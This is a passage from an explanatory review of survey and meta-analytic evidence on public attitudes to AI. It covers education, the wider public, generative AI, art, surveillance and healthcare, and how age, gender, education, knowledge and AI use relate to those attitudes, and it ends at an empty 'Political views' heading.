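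In March 2023, another 845 students rated the likelihood and severity of 38 possible harms. They were most worried that the software would ignore temporary problems and some of their strengths and weaknesses, make them doubt themselves, and put them under more pressure. When 1,165 students described possible harms in their own words, few mentioned hacking or data protection. Privacy is among the most common concerns in surveys about AI in general, perhaps partly because questionnaires often list it.

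Many students also feared wrong predictions, and the project's own results support this fear. Its best model used first-semester data to predict which computer science students would drop out, and had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of dropouts the model identified and the share of other students it correctly predicted would stay.

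Students wanted to decide which of their data the software could use and to have their predictions explained, and they opposed compulsory support for those predicted to do poorly. Students in a separate survey preferred universities to offer support to everyone equally. Conrad and colleagues point out that a university doing this wouldn't need to predict who was struggling.

### The wider public

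*Who supports or opposes the use of AI* (Gruenangerl and Prandner, 2025) provides some of the little evidence on what the general population thinks of AI in education. In July and August 2024, Gruenangerl and Prandner surveyed 2,302 people aged 14 and over, matched to Austria's online population by age, gender, education and region. About half rated how appropriate four uses of AI in schools were, and about half rated four uses in universities and research.

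For schools, people considered searching for information the most appropriate use of AI. They were more negative about using AI for translation than for writing the text of a presentation, perhaps because language lessons are supposed to teach translation. For universities and research, the least popular use was reviewing scientific work before publication, which 41% opposed. Most respondents weren't academics, and some may have known little about how such reviews work.

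In Austria, graduates were more critical of AI in schools than people with the least education, and people over 65 were more favourable than those aged 30 or under. But in the six-country study of teachers, neither age nor education mattered. Both results may be correct, since almost all the teachers were graduates, so the study couldn't show how graduates differ from other people. The Austrian differences were also small. Together, all the characteristics the researchers measured, including general attitudes to AI and technology, explained only about 12% of the variation in views on AI in schools.

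The Austrians also took a test on which everyday tools use AI, and 34% couldn't identify any. Those who did well were not significantly more favourable to AI in schools or universities. A school authority might therefore reassure teachers by training them but find that a similar campaign has little effect on parents.

At least one of the teachers' worries is common among the public. Most Britons surveyed in April 2026 thought AI tools were making people worse at thinking for themselves.

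### Generative AI in different occupations

*A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* searched two databases of academic research, found 4,818 papers and kept 243 published since 2019. It pooled the results of 163 of these in a meta-analysis, using regression coefficients (β), which show how strongly one answer predicts another when the other factors in the same study stay constant. Perceived usefulness, trust, enjoyment and confidence in using the technology were moderately good predictors of the intention to use generative AI, while ease of use and social influence were weaker predictors. Researchers have found similar results for self-driving cars.

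The pooled numbers are rough because each study controlled for different factors, so a β of 0.3 in one may not mean the same as in another. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The oldest studies appeared about three years before ChatGPT, so their respondents can't have been picturing the chatbots people use now.

Views vary by occupation and task. Managers tend to be positive because they expect more efficiency and innovation. In one study, 70% of psychiatrists thought generative AI could make paperwork more efficient, but most physicians didn't believe it could fully replace talking to patients. Research on ordinary employees has focused on fear and threats, so it isn't good evidence that employees are more negative than managers.

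The same differences appear among students preparing for these jobs. Art and design students worried about protecting their original work and about being replaced by AI, which can already generate the kind of images illustrators sell. Veterinary students were more receptive and didn't think AI could fully replace vets, whose work includes physical examinations that a chatbot can't do.

Designers tend to use generative AI even when it makes them anxious, but the evidence on why is inconsistent. The meta-analysis found that people in creative fields adopt it mainly because it is useful, and less because it is easy to use. Yet some individual studies in the same review found that ease of use, price and enjoyment made creators more willing to use it, while expecting it to improve their performance had no significant effect. These findings are hard to reconcile because usefulness and expected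 performance are nearly the same thing. A few unusual samples could explain the conflict, since only 36 studies covered the creative industries and fewer measured these factors.

### AI-made art and deepfakes

Several experiments in the same review found that people liked a work of art less when its label said that AI had made it. They tend to see human work as more artistic and unique, and AI work as mechanical. This suggests that they object at least partly to the use of AI itself, so better-looking pictures wouldn't necessarily change their minds. People are more accepting of AI art when they can interact with it or help make it.

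Attitudes also depend on how much human skill is involved. In one experiment, people rated AI-generated images as most creative when professional artists had written the instructions, less creative when AI had written them, and least creative when novices had. Survey questions that mention only "AI art" don't distinguish between these cases.

AI can also produce deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings, often of real people. People tend to think that others are more easily fooled by deepfakes than they are, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. This resembles the British finding that people think AI harms other people's thinking more than their own.

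Many people probably overestimate their ability to spot AI-made art, since it is becoming harder to tell apart from human work. Someone who tells a pollster that deepfakes are dangerous may mostly worry that other people will be fooled, and could support strict rules on deepfakes while taking few precautions themselves.

### Social media posts and simulated answers

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers analyse what people post about AI online. About 4% of the papers that Biały and colleagues reviewed use social media data. A common method is sentiment analysis, in which software classifies posts as positive, negative or neutral based on their wording.

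The share of posts that are negative can differ from the share of people who hold negative views. If 90 people like ChatGPT and each post about it once, while ten dislike it and each post 20 times, there will be 90 positive posts and 200 negative ones. 69% of the posts will then be negative, even though 90% of the people are favourable. Counting posts also leaves out people who never post about AI, who are probably less interested in it than those who do.

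Researchers also often don't know who is posting. A 2023 study of discussions about AI ethics on the Chinese platforms WeChat and Zhihu found that participants included scholars, journalists and people from the technology industry, as well as members of the public. Someone who promotes AI for a living may post about it every day. In a survey, researchers can ask people about their age and job and weight the answers to match the population, but they can rarely do this with posts.

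The tone of a post can be misleading too. "ChatGPT wrote my essay and my professor is furious" contains the word "furious", but the person who posted it may be delighted with ChatGPT. Posts are useful for finding out what people bring up without prompting and how quickly they react to news, but they can't show what share of a population holds a view.

Tao and colleagues had models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI respond to the OECD's survey statements as if they were teachers. All the models overstated the benefits teachers saw, and most overstated the risks. GPT-5.2 gave a higher risk score than real teachers in any country did. The models also gave nearly the same answers each time, whereas real teachers disagree with each other.

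Telling the models the teacher's country helped little. Gemini 3 Flash did best at ranking countries by perceived benefits (a correlation of about 0.7 with the real ranking), but its scores were off by an average of 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Newer models may do better, but researchers would need a real survey to check them.

### Whether using chatbots reduces worry

In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, but Americans became neither more favourable to AI nor noticeably more worried about it.

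People can find chatbots helpful without feeling better about AI in general. Far more Americans tell Pew that chatbots help their productivity than say chatbots hurt it, yet more expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. A person who saves an hour a week with ChatGPT learns little from that about whether AI will spread false information or put other people out of work.

Surveys give mixed results on whether people who use AI more view it more favourably. Austrians with the most experience of AI were more accepting of it in schools than those with little or none, but not significantly more accepting of it in universities and research. American workers who often use AI are more likely than occasional users to fear losing their jobs. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it for particular tasks, but also more aware of how much of their own work it can do.

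The meta-analysis of generative AI studies helps explain how people can worry about generative AI and still use it. People who saw more risk in it were much more worried (β = 0.49), but their attitudes were only slightly more negative (−0.14), and their intention to use it was barely lower (−0.07, not significant by the researchers' standard). People who found it more useful were also more worried (0.25). They may have been worried about what a capable system could do, in which case better chatbots could increase both use and worry.

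Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether anyone's worry changed after they started using a chatbot. Opposite trends can also cancel out in national totals, as with concern among younger and older Americans. To find out how using chatbots affects worry, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they first try one.

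## Why attitudes differ from one use to another

Separate surveys are a poor basis for comparing attitudes to different uses of AI. If Americans in one poll reject driverless taxis and Britons in another welcome AI that reads cancer scans, the difference may come from the country, the question wording or the year rather than the use. Asking the same people about several uses in one survey avoids most of this problem.

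### The same respondents, several uses

The survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024 asked all its UK respondents about eight uses of AI. The table shows six of them:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it (%) | Saw a benefit (%) | Were concerned (%) | Benefit minus concern (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90 | 91 | 39 | +52 |
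| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61 | 63 | 47 | +16 |
| Robotic care assistants | 24 | 55 | 58 | −3 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18 | 47 | 59 | −12 |
| Mental health chatbots | 25 | 36 | 63 | −27 |
| Driverless cars | 93 | 45 | 75 | −30 |

The other two uses were assessing cancer risk from a scan and assessing whether someone will repay a loan. Cancer risk assessment had the highest net benefit score of the eight uses, at 1.34 on a scale from −3 to 3, and 86% of respondents saw a benefit in it. Loan assessment had a slightly positive score.

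Among the six uses in the table, the share of people who saw a benefit varies by 55 percentage points, and the share who were concerned varies by 36. Each use worried a large minority, so a use's popularity depended more on whether people saw a benefit in it. The two uses that nearly everyone had heard of are at opposite ends of the table, so being well known didn't make a use popular.

The order of the uses also seems steadier than the level of concern. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's first survey, from November 2022, people were more likely to be concerned about driverless cars (72%) than about any of the other 16 uses. Two years later, the net score had fallen from 1.58 to 1.34 for cancer scans and from 1.23 to 1.17 for facial recognition, but both were still high. The first survey left out Northern Ireland, so small changes may not mean much.

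Other surveys that compare uses have similar results. In the 2022 round of the Melbourne survey, people in 17 countries rated health care as the most beneficial area for AI and human resources as one of the least. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans whether they would be comfortable with AI doing four tasks. Just over half (53%) were comfortable with it helping police to identify suspects, for instance by facial recognition. Far fewer were comfortable with it screening job applications (30%), loan applications (27%) or health insurance claims (23%).

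Insurance claims were the least popular of the four, although 59% of the same respondents thought AI would do more good than harm in medical advances. Detecting a tumour and deciding whether insurance will pay for its removal are both part of health care, so an area of use can be too broad to explain much about attitudes.

*Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government survey from 2023, made respondents choose between pairs of applications with stated risks and benefits. The application itself generally influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits did. People were particularly positive about using AI to detect cancer and to identify people who need financial support. They were averse to using it to mark homework or to assess the risk that someone won't repay a loan.

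Using AI to identify people who need money is similar to using it to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits, but the British public likes the first use and is more concerned than hopeful about the second. One possible reason is that the first finds people to help, while the second can turn down someone who has asked for help. Screening loans, insurance claims and job applications can also lead to refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, because loan assessment had a slightly positive score in the 2024 survey.

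### Perceived benefit and risk in 71 scenarios

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany compared many more uses. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes their online survey of 1,100 people, who matched the German population by age, gender and region. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on how likely, risky and useful the development was, and how positive or negative it was overall.

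People gave the most positive ratings to scenarios in which AI improved people's health, supported conversation for elderly people or helped with everyday tasks. They rated AI in warfare, AI that makes life-and-death decisions and AI that monitors private life among the most negatively. On average, people saw more risk than benefit and gave negative overall ratings. These averages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, and they included some that hardly anyone would welcome, such as criminals misusing AI.

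The researchers then tested how well the other ratings predicted the overall rating. Perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor. Perceived risk was a weaker predictor, and perceived likelihood had no significant effect. Together, perceived benefit and risk explained over 96% of the variation between scenarios.

This figure is high partly because about 230 people rated each scenario, so individual differences mostly cancelled out in the averages. Individual answers, such as those in the German hospital experiment by Kühne and colleagues, are much harder to predict. Asking how useful something is and asking how positive it is overall are also nearly the same question. The result therefore confirms that people who approve of a use also see a benefit in it, but it doesn't explain why they see one.

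Brauner concludes that developers who want people to accept AI may do better to show its benefits than to reduce its risks, though he calls this conclusion controversial. But comparing one scenario with another can't show what would happen if someone made a particular system safer. When Kühne and colleagues varied how safe the AI was, support fell clearly if it made more errors than doctors or if nobody monitored it, so reducing risks can matter too.

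The German ratings also conflict with the British ones on AI in care. Germans liked the idea of AI supporting conversation for the elderly, while Britons were slightly negative about robotic care assistants, and 82% were concerned that people would miss out on human interaction. The word "support" may explain the difference, because it doesn't imply that AI would replace a human carer.

### Capability and personal treatment

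Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that people prefer AI to a human only when AI seems more capable than people at the task and the task does not seem to require personal treatment. Otherwise, people prefer the human.

To test this, the researchers pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Each study had compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to a person doing the same task. Coders rated how capable AI would seem at each task and how necessary personal treatment would seem, and these ratings divided the studies into four groups. The table gives the average effect sizes (Cohen's d) after the researchers removed eight extreme results. A positive number means people preferred AI.

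| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Samples | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 46 | +0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | 14 | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | 53 | −0.36 |
| No | No | 35 | −0.47 |

People preferred AI only in the first group, as the framework predicts. Attitudes were no worse when both conditions failed than when only one did. The pattern was the same when the researchers moved the cut-off between "yes" and "no", and when they kept only the better-designed studies.

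Sorting the tasks by how much logic or emotion each involved didn't identify those for which people prefer AI. Where AI seemed more capable, people were no more averse to it in emotional decisions (0.18) than in unemotional ones (0.07). People seem to resist AI because they want individual attention rather than because the subject is emotional.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of a use where people tend to prefer AI. Forecasting depends on finding patterns in a lot of data, and it involves no person whose circumstances need to be understood, so it meets both of the framework's conditions.

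AI has matched or beaten people at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients still hesitate to rely on it because they want personal treatment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people want a doctor who can see them as distinct from others.

A job interview probably meets neither condition for the applicant, who may doubt that software can judge character and also wants someone to consider their own history. A recruiter with 500 applications may see screening as impersonal work that AI does better, a point MIT Sloan makes about ranking résumés. Whether people want personal treatment therefore depends on who is answering as well as on the task.

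The 2024 British survey allows a rough check of the first condition. For seven of the eight uses, the list of possible benefits that respondents could pick from included AI doing the task better than people. The share who picked it was 66% for facial recognition (more accurate than police officers), 46% for predicting cancer (more accurate than doctors), 37% for robotic carers, 32% for driverless cars, 30% for loans, 23% for welfare benefits and 7% for mental health chatbots. Facial recognition and cancer prediction also had the highest net benefit scores, and mental health chatbots had one of the lowest. Driverless cars were less popular than their rank on this measure would suggest.

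For the second condition, 59% were concerned that AI assessing loans would not account for individual differences, and 60% had the same concern about welfare benefits. This wasn't among the three most common concerns about cancer scans, although the lists of concerns differed between uses. Perhaps people want personal treatment when a doctor explains a result or recommends an operation, but care less about who examines the image. That would help explain why AI that reads scans is so popular in surveys, even though the framework counts diagnosis as a task for which people resist AI.

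The evidence for the framework has weaknesses. The coders judged how AI would seem to people, and the participants may have seen it differently. The studies date from 2000 to 2022, so many of the participants were picturing much weaker technology than today's. It is unsurprising that people prefer AI where it seems better than a person. The framework's more informative claim is that they reject a more capable AI when they want personal treatment, but only 14 samples in the table tested this directly.

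### Surveillance and political differences

Surveillance is the clearest example of what the framework can't explain. In the study by Boudreaux and colleagues, far more Americans supported using number plate readers to track a suspect's car than to identify the owners of cars at polling places. The technology is equally capable in both cases, and neither task calls for personal treatment. The two uses differ in whom the government is watching and whether it has any right to watch them.

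The framework also assumes a choice between AI and a person doing the same task. Police could never follow everyone at a protest on foot, so the realistic alternative to tracking their phones is often no tracking at all. Someone who opposes such tracking may have no view on whether software or an officer would do it better.

The gap between left and right also varies by use. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, divided respondents to the 2024 British survey by their general political views. The most left-wing third and the most right-wing third gave almost the same net scores to cancer scans (1.3 and 1.4). But the left gave a lower score than the right to facial recognition in policing (0.8 and 1.5), and on welfare eligibility the left was negative (−0.6) and the right slightly positive (0.2).

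If the two groups had disagreed mainly about how well AI works, they should have disagreed about cancer scans as well. They were probably disagreeing partly about policing and welfare themselves, as they would have without AI. Driverless cars had the same poor score from both groups (−0.7), so doubts about them don't seem to depend on whether someone is left-wing or right-wing.

### How strongly people prefer a human

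Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 participants. Like Qin and colleagues, they covered experiments that compare responses to AI with responses to a human, not opinion polls. An effect size of zero could therefore mean that people dislike both equally.

The average d was −0.21, meaning people rated AI about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the human. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 0.3 points.

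Another way to understand the number is to pick one rating of the human and one of the AI at random. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, the difference between the two ratings has an average of 0.21 standard deviations and a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the human's rating is higher is

Φ(0.21 / 1.41) = Φ(0.15) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The human therefore comes out ahead about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

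The experiments behind this average differ widely in their results. Under the researchers' model, a new comparison could plausibly show anything from a strong preference for the human (−1.20) to a fairly strong preference for AI (0.78). *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output for this meta-analysis, gives averages by area of use. The last column of the table applies the calculation above to each average.

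| Area | Effect sizes | Average d | Human rating is higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 | 53 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 | 55 |
| Health care | 55 | −0.19 | 55 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 | 57 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 | 61 |
| Legal and public safety | 28 | −0.45 | 62 |
| Transport | 7 | −0.80 | 71 |

Only attitudes to AI in social welfare and in legal and public safety differ clearly from attitudes to AI in operations and management. The gap is largest for transport, but that estimate comes from seven effect sizes, and the gap could be due to chance.

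In these experiments, people are no more favourable to AI in health care than in entertainment, although health care is among the most popular areas in surveys. Public safety is among the areas where they are least favourable, yet facial recognition in policing is very popular in Britain. A likely reason is that about 80% of the comparisons in the experiments involved AI with extensive autonomy, whereas survey questions about cancer scans and facial recognition more often make people think of a doctor or police officer using AI.

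The type of AI may matter too. Responses to robots were far more negative (−0.83) than responses to algorithms (−0.24) or AI assistants (−0.22), but the robot figure comes from only 13 effect sizes. Qin and colleagues instead found a stronger preference for AI with physical robots than with algorithms. Their studies included robots in hotels and restaurants, which people may find more appealing than robots elsewhere. Because these results conflict, it is unclear whether people respond less favorably to AI when it has a physical form.

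The evidence here only weakly supports the popular explanation that people resist AI because the stakes are high. The average was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The use of AI on cancer scans is also evidence against this explanation, since it is among the uses with the highest stakes and the most public support.

Which human AI is compared with seems to matter more. People preferred a human expert to AI (−0.27), but had no preference between AI and someone without expertise (0.01). This may explain some of the differences between areas, because the alternative to AI is a doctor in medicine but often a friend when choosing a restaurant. It also means the same medical chatbot could be unwelcome to patients who can easily see a doctor but appeal to those who can't.

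Experimental design also affected the results. When the same participants judged both AI and a human, the preference for the human was about twice as strong (−0.38) as when each participant judged only one (−0.19). This fits the conflicting American results on medical diagnoses, in which people trusted AI less if they could compare it with a doctor.

Zehnle and colleagues also argue that resistance to AI shrinks in more realistic studies, but the separate comparisons give this only limited support. Average resistance was weaker in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14) than in those that didn't (−0.23), but stronger in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21). Neither difference was statistically significant.

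Resistance also seems to have weakened over time, from an average of −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. In the newer studies, people's beliefs about AI, such as how competent it is, were no more negative than their beliefs about humans (0.02), but their feelings about AI were still more negative (−0.17).

This seems to contradict the American polls in which concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, but the experiments end in 2023 and mostly ask about a single task. A person can think that AI has become better at forecasting sales and also be more worried than before about its effect on society.

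### Assisting people and replacing them

Whether AI assists people or replaces them predicts attitudes more consistently than the area of use does. AI assists people when it informs or advises someone who then decides, and replaces them when it makes the decision or does the task itself. In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, people had no clear preference between a human and AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), but they preferred a human to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28).

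Li, Lai and Wang (2025) examined this distinction in *From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, which pooled 287 effect sizes from experiments with about 119,000 people. The average d was −0.15, so a random rating of the human would be higher than a random rating of the AI about 54% of the time. Like the reviews of health care, the three meta-analyses probably share many of their studies.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge AI as a tool or as an agent, something that acts by itself and that they treat a little like a person. If people see AI as a tool, they should like one that does many jobs, as a phone does. If they see it as an agent, they should prefer a specialist, as someone getting divorced would prefer a divorce lawyer to a general one, and should dislike handing over control.

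The results supported both the view of AI as a tool and the view of AI as an agent. People were more accepting of general-purpose AI than of specialised AI, by 0.28 standard deviations, which fits the tool view. They were less accepting of AI that acts than of AI that advises, by 0.34, which fits the agent view. Human-like AI was less popular, by 0.38, even though designers often make AI more human-like to win people over.

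The same analysis estimated how much other features of the AI and the task mattered:

- AI that seemed more capable than people: +0.48
- tasks that involve moral judgement: −0.20
- tasks that involve sensitive personal data: −0.23
- tasks that affect people other than the user: −0.06 (not statistically significant)

If these effects don't depend on one another, the estimates can be added up. Acceptance would then be about 0.77 lower (0.34 + 0.20 + 0.23) for AI that uses sensitive data to act by itself on a moral question, such as whether to take a child into care, than for AI that gives advice on a task with no moral or private side. Making the AI seem more capable than people would recover 0.48 of that. The estimates come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

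The health care studies suggest that people may prefer AI that assists a person because that person can check the software and answer for its mistakes. When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should focus on most, the most common answer was human control and oversight, given by 45% of respondents.

People are more favourable to AI that supports someone than to AI that works alone, where surveys cover both roles within one area, such as medicine or the military. This probably explains part of why people view AI in health care favourably, since questions about medical AI are often about helping doctors, whereas a driverless car replaces the driver by definition.

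In practice, the boundary between software that advises and software that decides is less clear than survey questions make it seem. A welfare officer who has two minutes for each case may approve whatever the software recommends. The officer still formally makes the decision, but uses little of their own judgement. People seem aware of this risk. In the 2024 British survey, between 57% and 64% of respondents, depending on the use, were concerned that professionals would rely too heavily on technology when assessing cancer risk, loans or welfare claims, or when using facial recognition.

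Surveys that mention a human decision-maker therefore need to specify what that person can do, including whether they can overrule a result and how long they have to check it. The German hospital experiment came closest to doing this by varying how often doctors monitored the AI.

Keeping a human in charge doesn't make every use acceptable. Most Americans don't support number plate readers at polling places, even though the readers only give information to officials, who decide what to do with it.

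## Differences between people: age, gender, education, knowledge, politics and trust

Even popular uses of AI have opponents, and research on them usually starts with age, gender and education. Biały and colleagues conclude that younger people, men and people with more education are more favourable to AI, whatever the area of use. Their examples include an American study of self-driving cars, a Melbourne survey about AI in disaster management and a Japanese survey about health care. These surveys all date from 2023 or earlier, and American surveys from 2026 no longer show younger people to be more favourable.

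### Age

Older Americans used to be far more worried than younger ones about AI in daily life. McClain and Park give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited, from which the last column follows:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap between oldest and youngest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
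| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

The gap nearly closed in two years because adults under 30 became much more concerned. Young adults are still more likely than the oldest group to be mainly excited (11% against 4%), but 25% of young adults were mainly excited in 2021.

Fear about jobs probably explains part of this change. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, a larger increase than in any other age group. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, cites European Commission data showing the same fear among younger workers. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more pessimistic about jobs (from 69% to 72%) while their general concern fell by nine points, so fear about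 jobs can't be the only cause.

Younger Americans use ChatGPT more than older ones (57% of adults under 50 in February 2026, compared with 28% of older adults), but Gottfried and colleagues found that under-30s were the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that, among Americans aged 14 to 29, the share who said AI made them excited fell by 14 points in a year to 22%, while the share who said it made them angry rose by nine points to 31%. The survey had 1,572 respondents and took place in February and March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

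In mid-2025, older people in Britain were still much more worried about AI than younger people. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey of 3,727 adults by Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. In the survey, 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI as primarily a risk, compared with 41% of those aged 65 to 74. The question was different from Pew's, and young Britons may have become more worried since then, as young Americans did over the following year.

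Gilbert and Zandermann suggest that public opinion may become more accepting as today's young optimists grow older, which would require them to stay optimistic. In the United States, concern among under-30s rose by 24 points in five years, much faster than opinion changes when one generation replaces another.

The effect of age also varies by use. In a 2022 British survey that Gilbert and Zandermann cite, 62% of people over 55 accepted AI diagnosing minor health problems, compared with 54% of all adults. Older people see doctors more often, so they may have more to gain from faster diagnosis. But older Americans are much less willing than younger ones to try a driverless taxi. In a 2024 Japanese survey, age was not linked to support for autonomous weapons.

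### Gender and education

American women are less likely than men to expect AI to affect them positively. According to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026), 29% of men and 17% of women expected a positive effect over the next 20 years when asked in February 2026. The difference was smaller for negative effects: 27% of men and 33% of women expected one. More women than men were unsure.

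By 2026, women were about as likely as men to use chatbots, and 44% of each group used ChatGPT, but women were still less optimistic about AI. Two years earlier, men had been 11 percentage points more likely to use chatbots, according to The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing*. Men are still more likely to use them daily, so some of the remaining difference in attitudes could come from how much people use AI or what they use it for.

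In the British survey, women were 6% less likely than men to see AI as an opportunity for society, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, use of AI and other factors. The difference is modest, but the adjustment removes any part of the gap that comes from women using AI less, so the gap before adjustment could be larger.

Some surveys find no gender gap, or find that women are more positive than men. The 2022 round of the Melbourne survey found negligible gender differences across its 17 countries. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), 68% of women approved of AI, compared with 59% of men. The same survey found the usual age pattern, with 70% approval in the youngest group and 58% in the oldest, so its sample wasn't unusual in every respect. Gender seems to matter much more for driverless taxis. In 2025, nearly twice as many American men as women said they were likely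 to try one.

Education has a similarly modest effect on general views. British graduates were 5% more likely than otherwise similar people to see AI as an opportunity for society. Jobs may matter too. Biały and colleagues review a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI making decisions, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. One possible reason is that executives can usually choose where to use such a system, while a warehouse worker, for example, may have to follow its instructions.

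Graduates can also have more to lose from AI. In Britain in 2026, they were more worried than other workers that AI would replace their own jobs, and in Austria they were more critical of AI in schools.

Attitudes can also vary with income and ethnicity. Sippy and colleagues report that Britons on low incomes were more concerned than richer people about all eight uses in the 2024 survey, and saw less benefit in them. Black respondents were much more concerned about facial recognition in policing (57%, against 39% of the public), which has a record of bias against ethnic minorities. But a group's view of one use is a poor guide to its view of AI in general, since black and Asian people were more likely than average to see benefits in chatbots and driverless cars.

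### Knowledge

It is tempting to think that people fear AI because they don't understand it. If so, those who know more should see less risk, but Araujo and colleagues (2020) found no sign of this in a Dutch study of automated decision-making. They distinguished general knowledge, measured by education, from specific knowledge of programming, AI and algorithms. Their results, as Biały and colleagues summarise them, were:

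| Characteristic | Perceived usefulness | Perceived fairness | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | Higher | No link reported | No link |
| More knowledge of programming, AI and algorithms | Higher | Higher | No link |
| More concern about online privacy | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| More confidence in using the internet | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Someone who understands how an algorithm works can see more uses for it, but also more ways it could go wrong. These two effects could cancel out in the figures for risk. Or people may judge risk by things a programming course doesn't cover, such as whether they trust the organisation that will hold their data. The prominence of privacy in the results fits the second explanation. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, which covers 64 studies, also lists privacy and trust among the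 key factors.

Knowledge can even increase concern. According to Biały and colleagues, people with more computer and AI literacy sometimes see more risk because they know more about how systems use personal data.

*Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (2026) surveyed 981 US adults, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. People with higher science literacy had more negative views of AI, although people who trusted science had more positive views. These results seem inconsistent, since one would expect people who know more science to trust it more. But the study tested several explanations at once, so the literacy result probably compares people with similar levels of trust. Among them, those who know more science may be better at noticing exaggerated claims about AI.

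Confidence seems to relate to attitudes differently than knowledge does. In the same study, people who saw AI as a threat had more negative opinions of it, but this link was weaker among those with more "science efficacy", roughly confidence in dealing with science. The Dutch finding about confidence in using the internet is similar. People who feel able to cope with a new technology may worry less about it, even if they know no more about how it works. This could also explain why self-rated knowledge tends to be more strongly linked to approval than tested knowledge is, as in the six-country study of teachers.

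### Use and familiarity

People who use AI are usually much more favourable to it than people who don't. In the British survey, 56% of workers who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work at least weekly. The American survey of people aged 14 to 29 found even wider gaps in how AI made them feel:

| Feeling | Daily users (%) | People who never use AI (%) |
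|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69 | 28 |
| Excited | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 38 | 2 |
| Anxious | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 18 | 59 |

A cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once, can't show whether using AI caused these differences. Suppose 50 people like AI and 50 dislike it, and 40 of those who like it start using it, but only 10 of those who dislike it do. Even if nobody's opinion then changes, 80% of the users (40 out of 50) will like AI, compared with 20% of the non-users (10 out of 50).

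Adjusting for demographic differences doesn't solve this problem. Gilbert and Zandermann compared people of similar age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, and weekly users were still 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society. But people who are alike in these ways can have quite different views of AI before they start using it. Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge that approval may lead to use, and use to more approval.

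Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would help, but it wouldn't rule out a common cause, such as a new job that requires AI and also brings enthusiastic colleagues. Giving a randomly chosen group access to AI would address this problem.

Gallup's yearly surveys show that excitement about AI can fall even among frequent users. Young Americans used AI about as often in 2026 as in 2025, but the share of daily users who felt excited about it fell from 62% to 44%. They may have had disappointing experiences or heard the same bad news about jobs as everyone else. The daily users may also have been different people in each year. If the keenest people adopted AI first, less keen later adopters could have lowered the share without anyone becoming less excited.

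Being familiar with a task is different from being familiar with AI. Biały and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Horowitz and colleagues which suggests that people who know the tasks AI automates may be less supportive of it. They may know of difficult cases that outsiders wouldn't think of, or they may not want to lose work they enjoy or get paid for. In research on social media posts about generative AI, illustrators and lawyers were more negative, as were cybersecurity professionals, who presumably know more about software than most people. Marketers and educators were more positive.

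Researchers who ask about "familiarity" with AI need to specify what they mean. A radiologist may have used AI for years and know a lot about reading scans, but know little about how the software works. Each of these could affect her attitude differently.

### Political views

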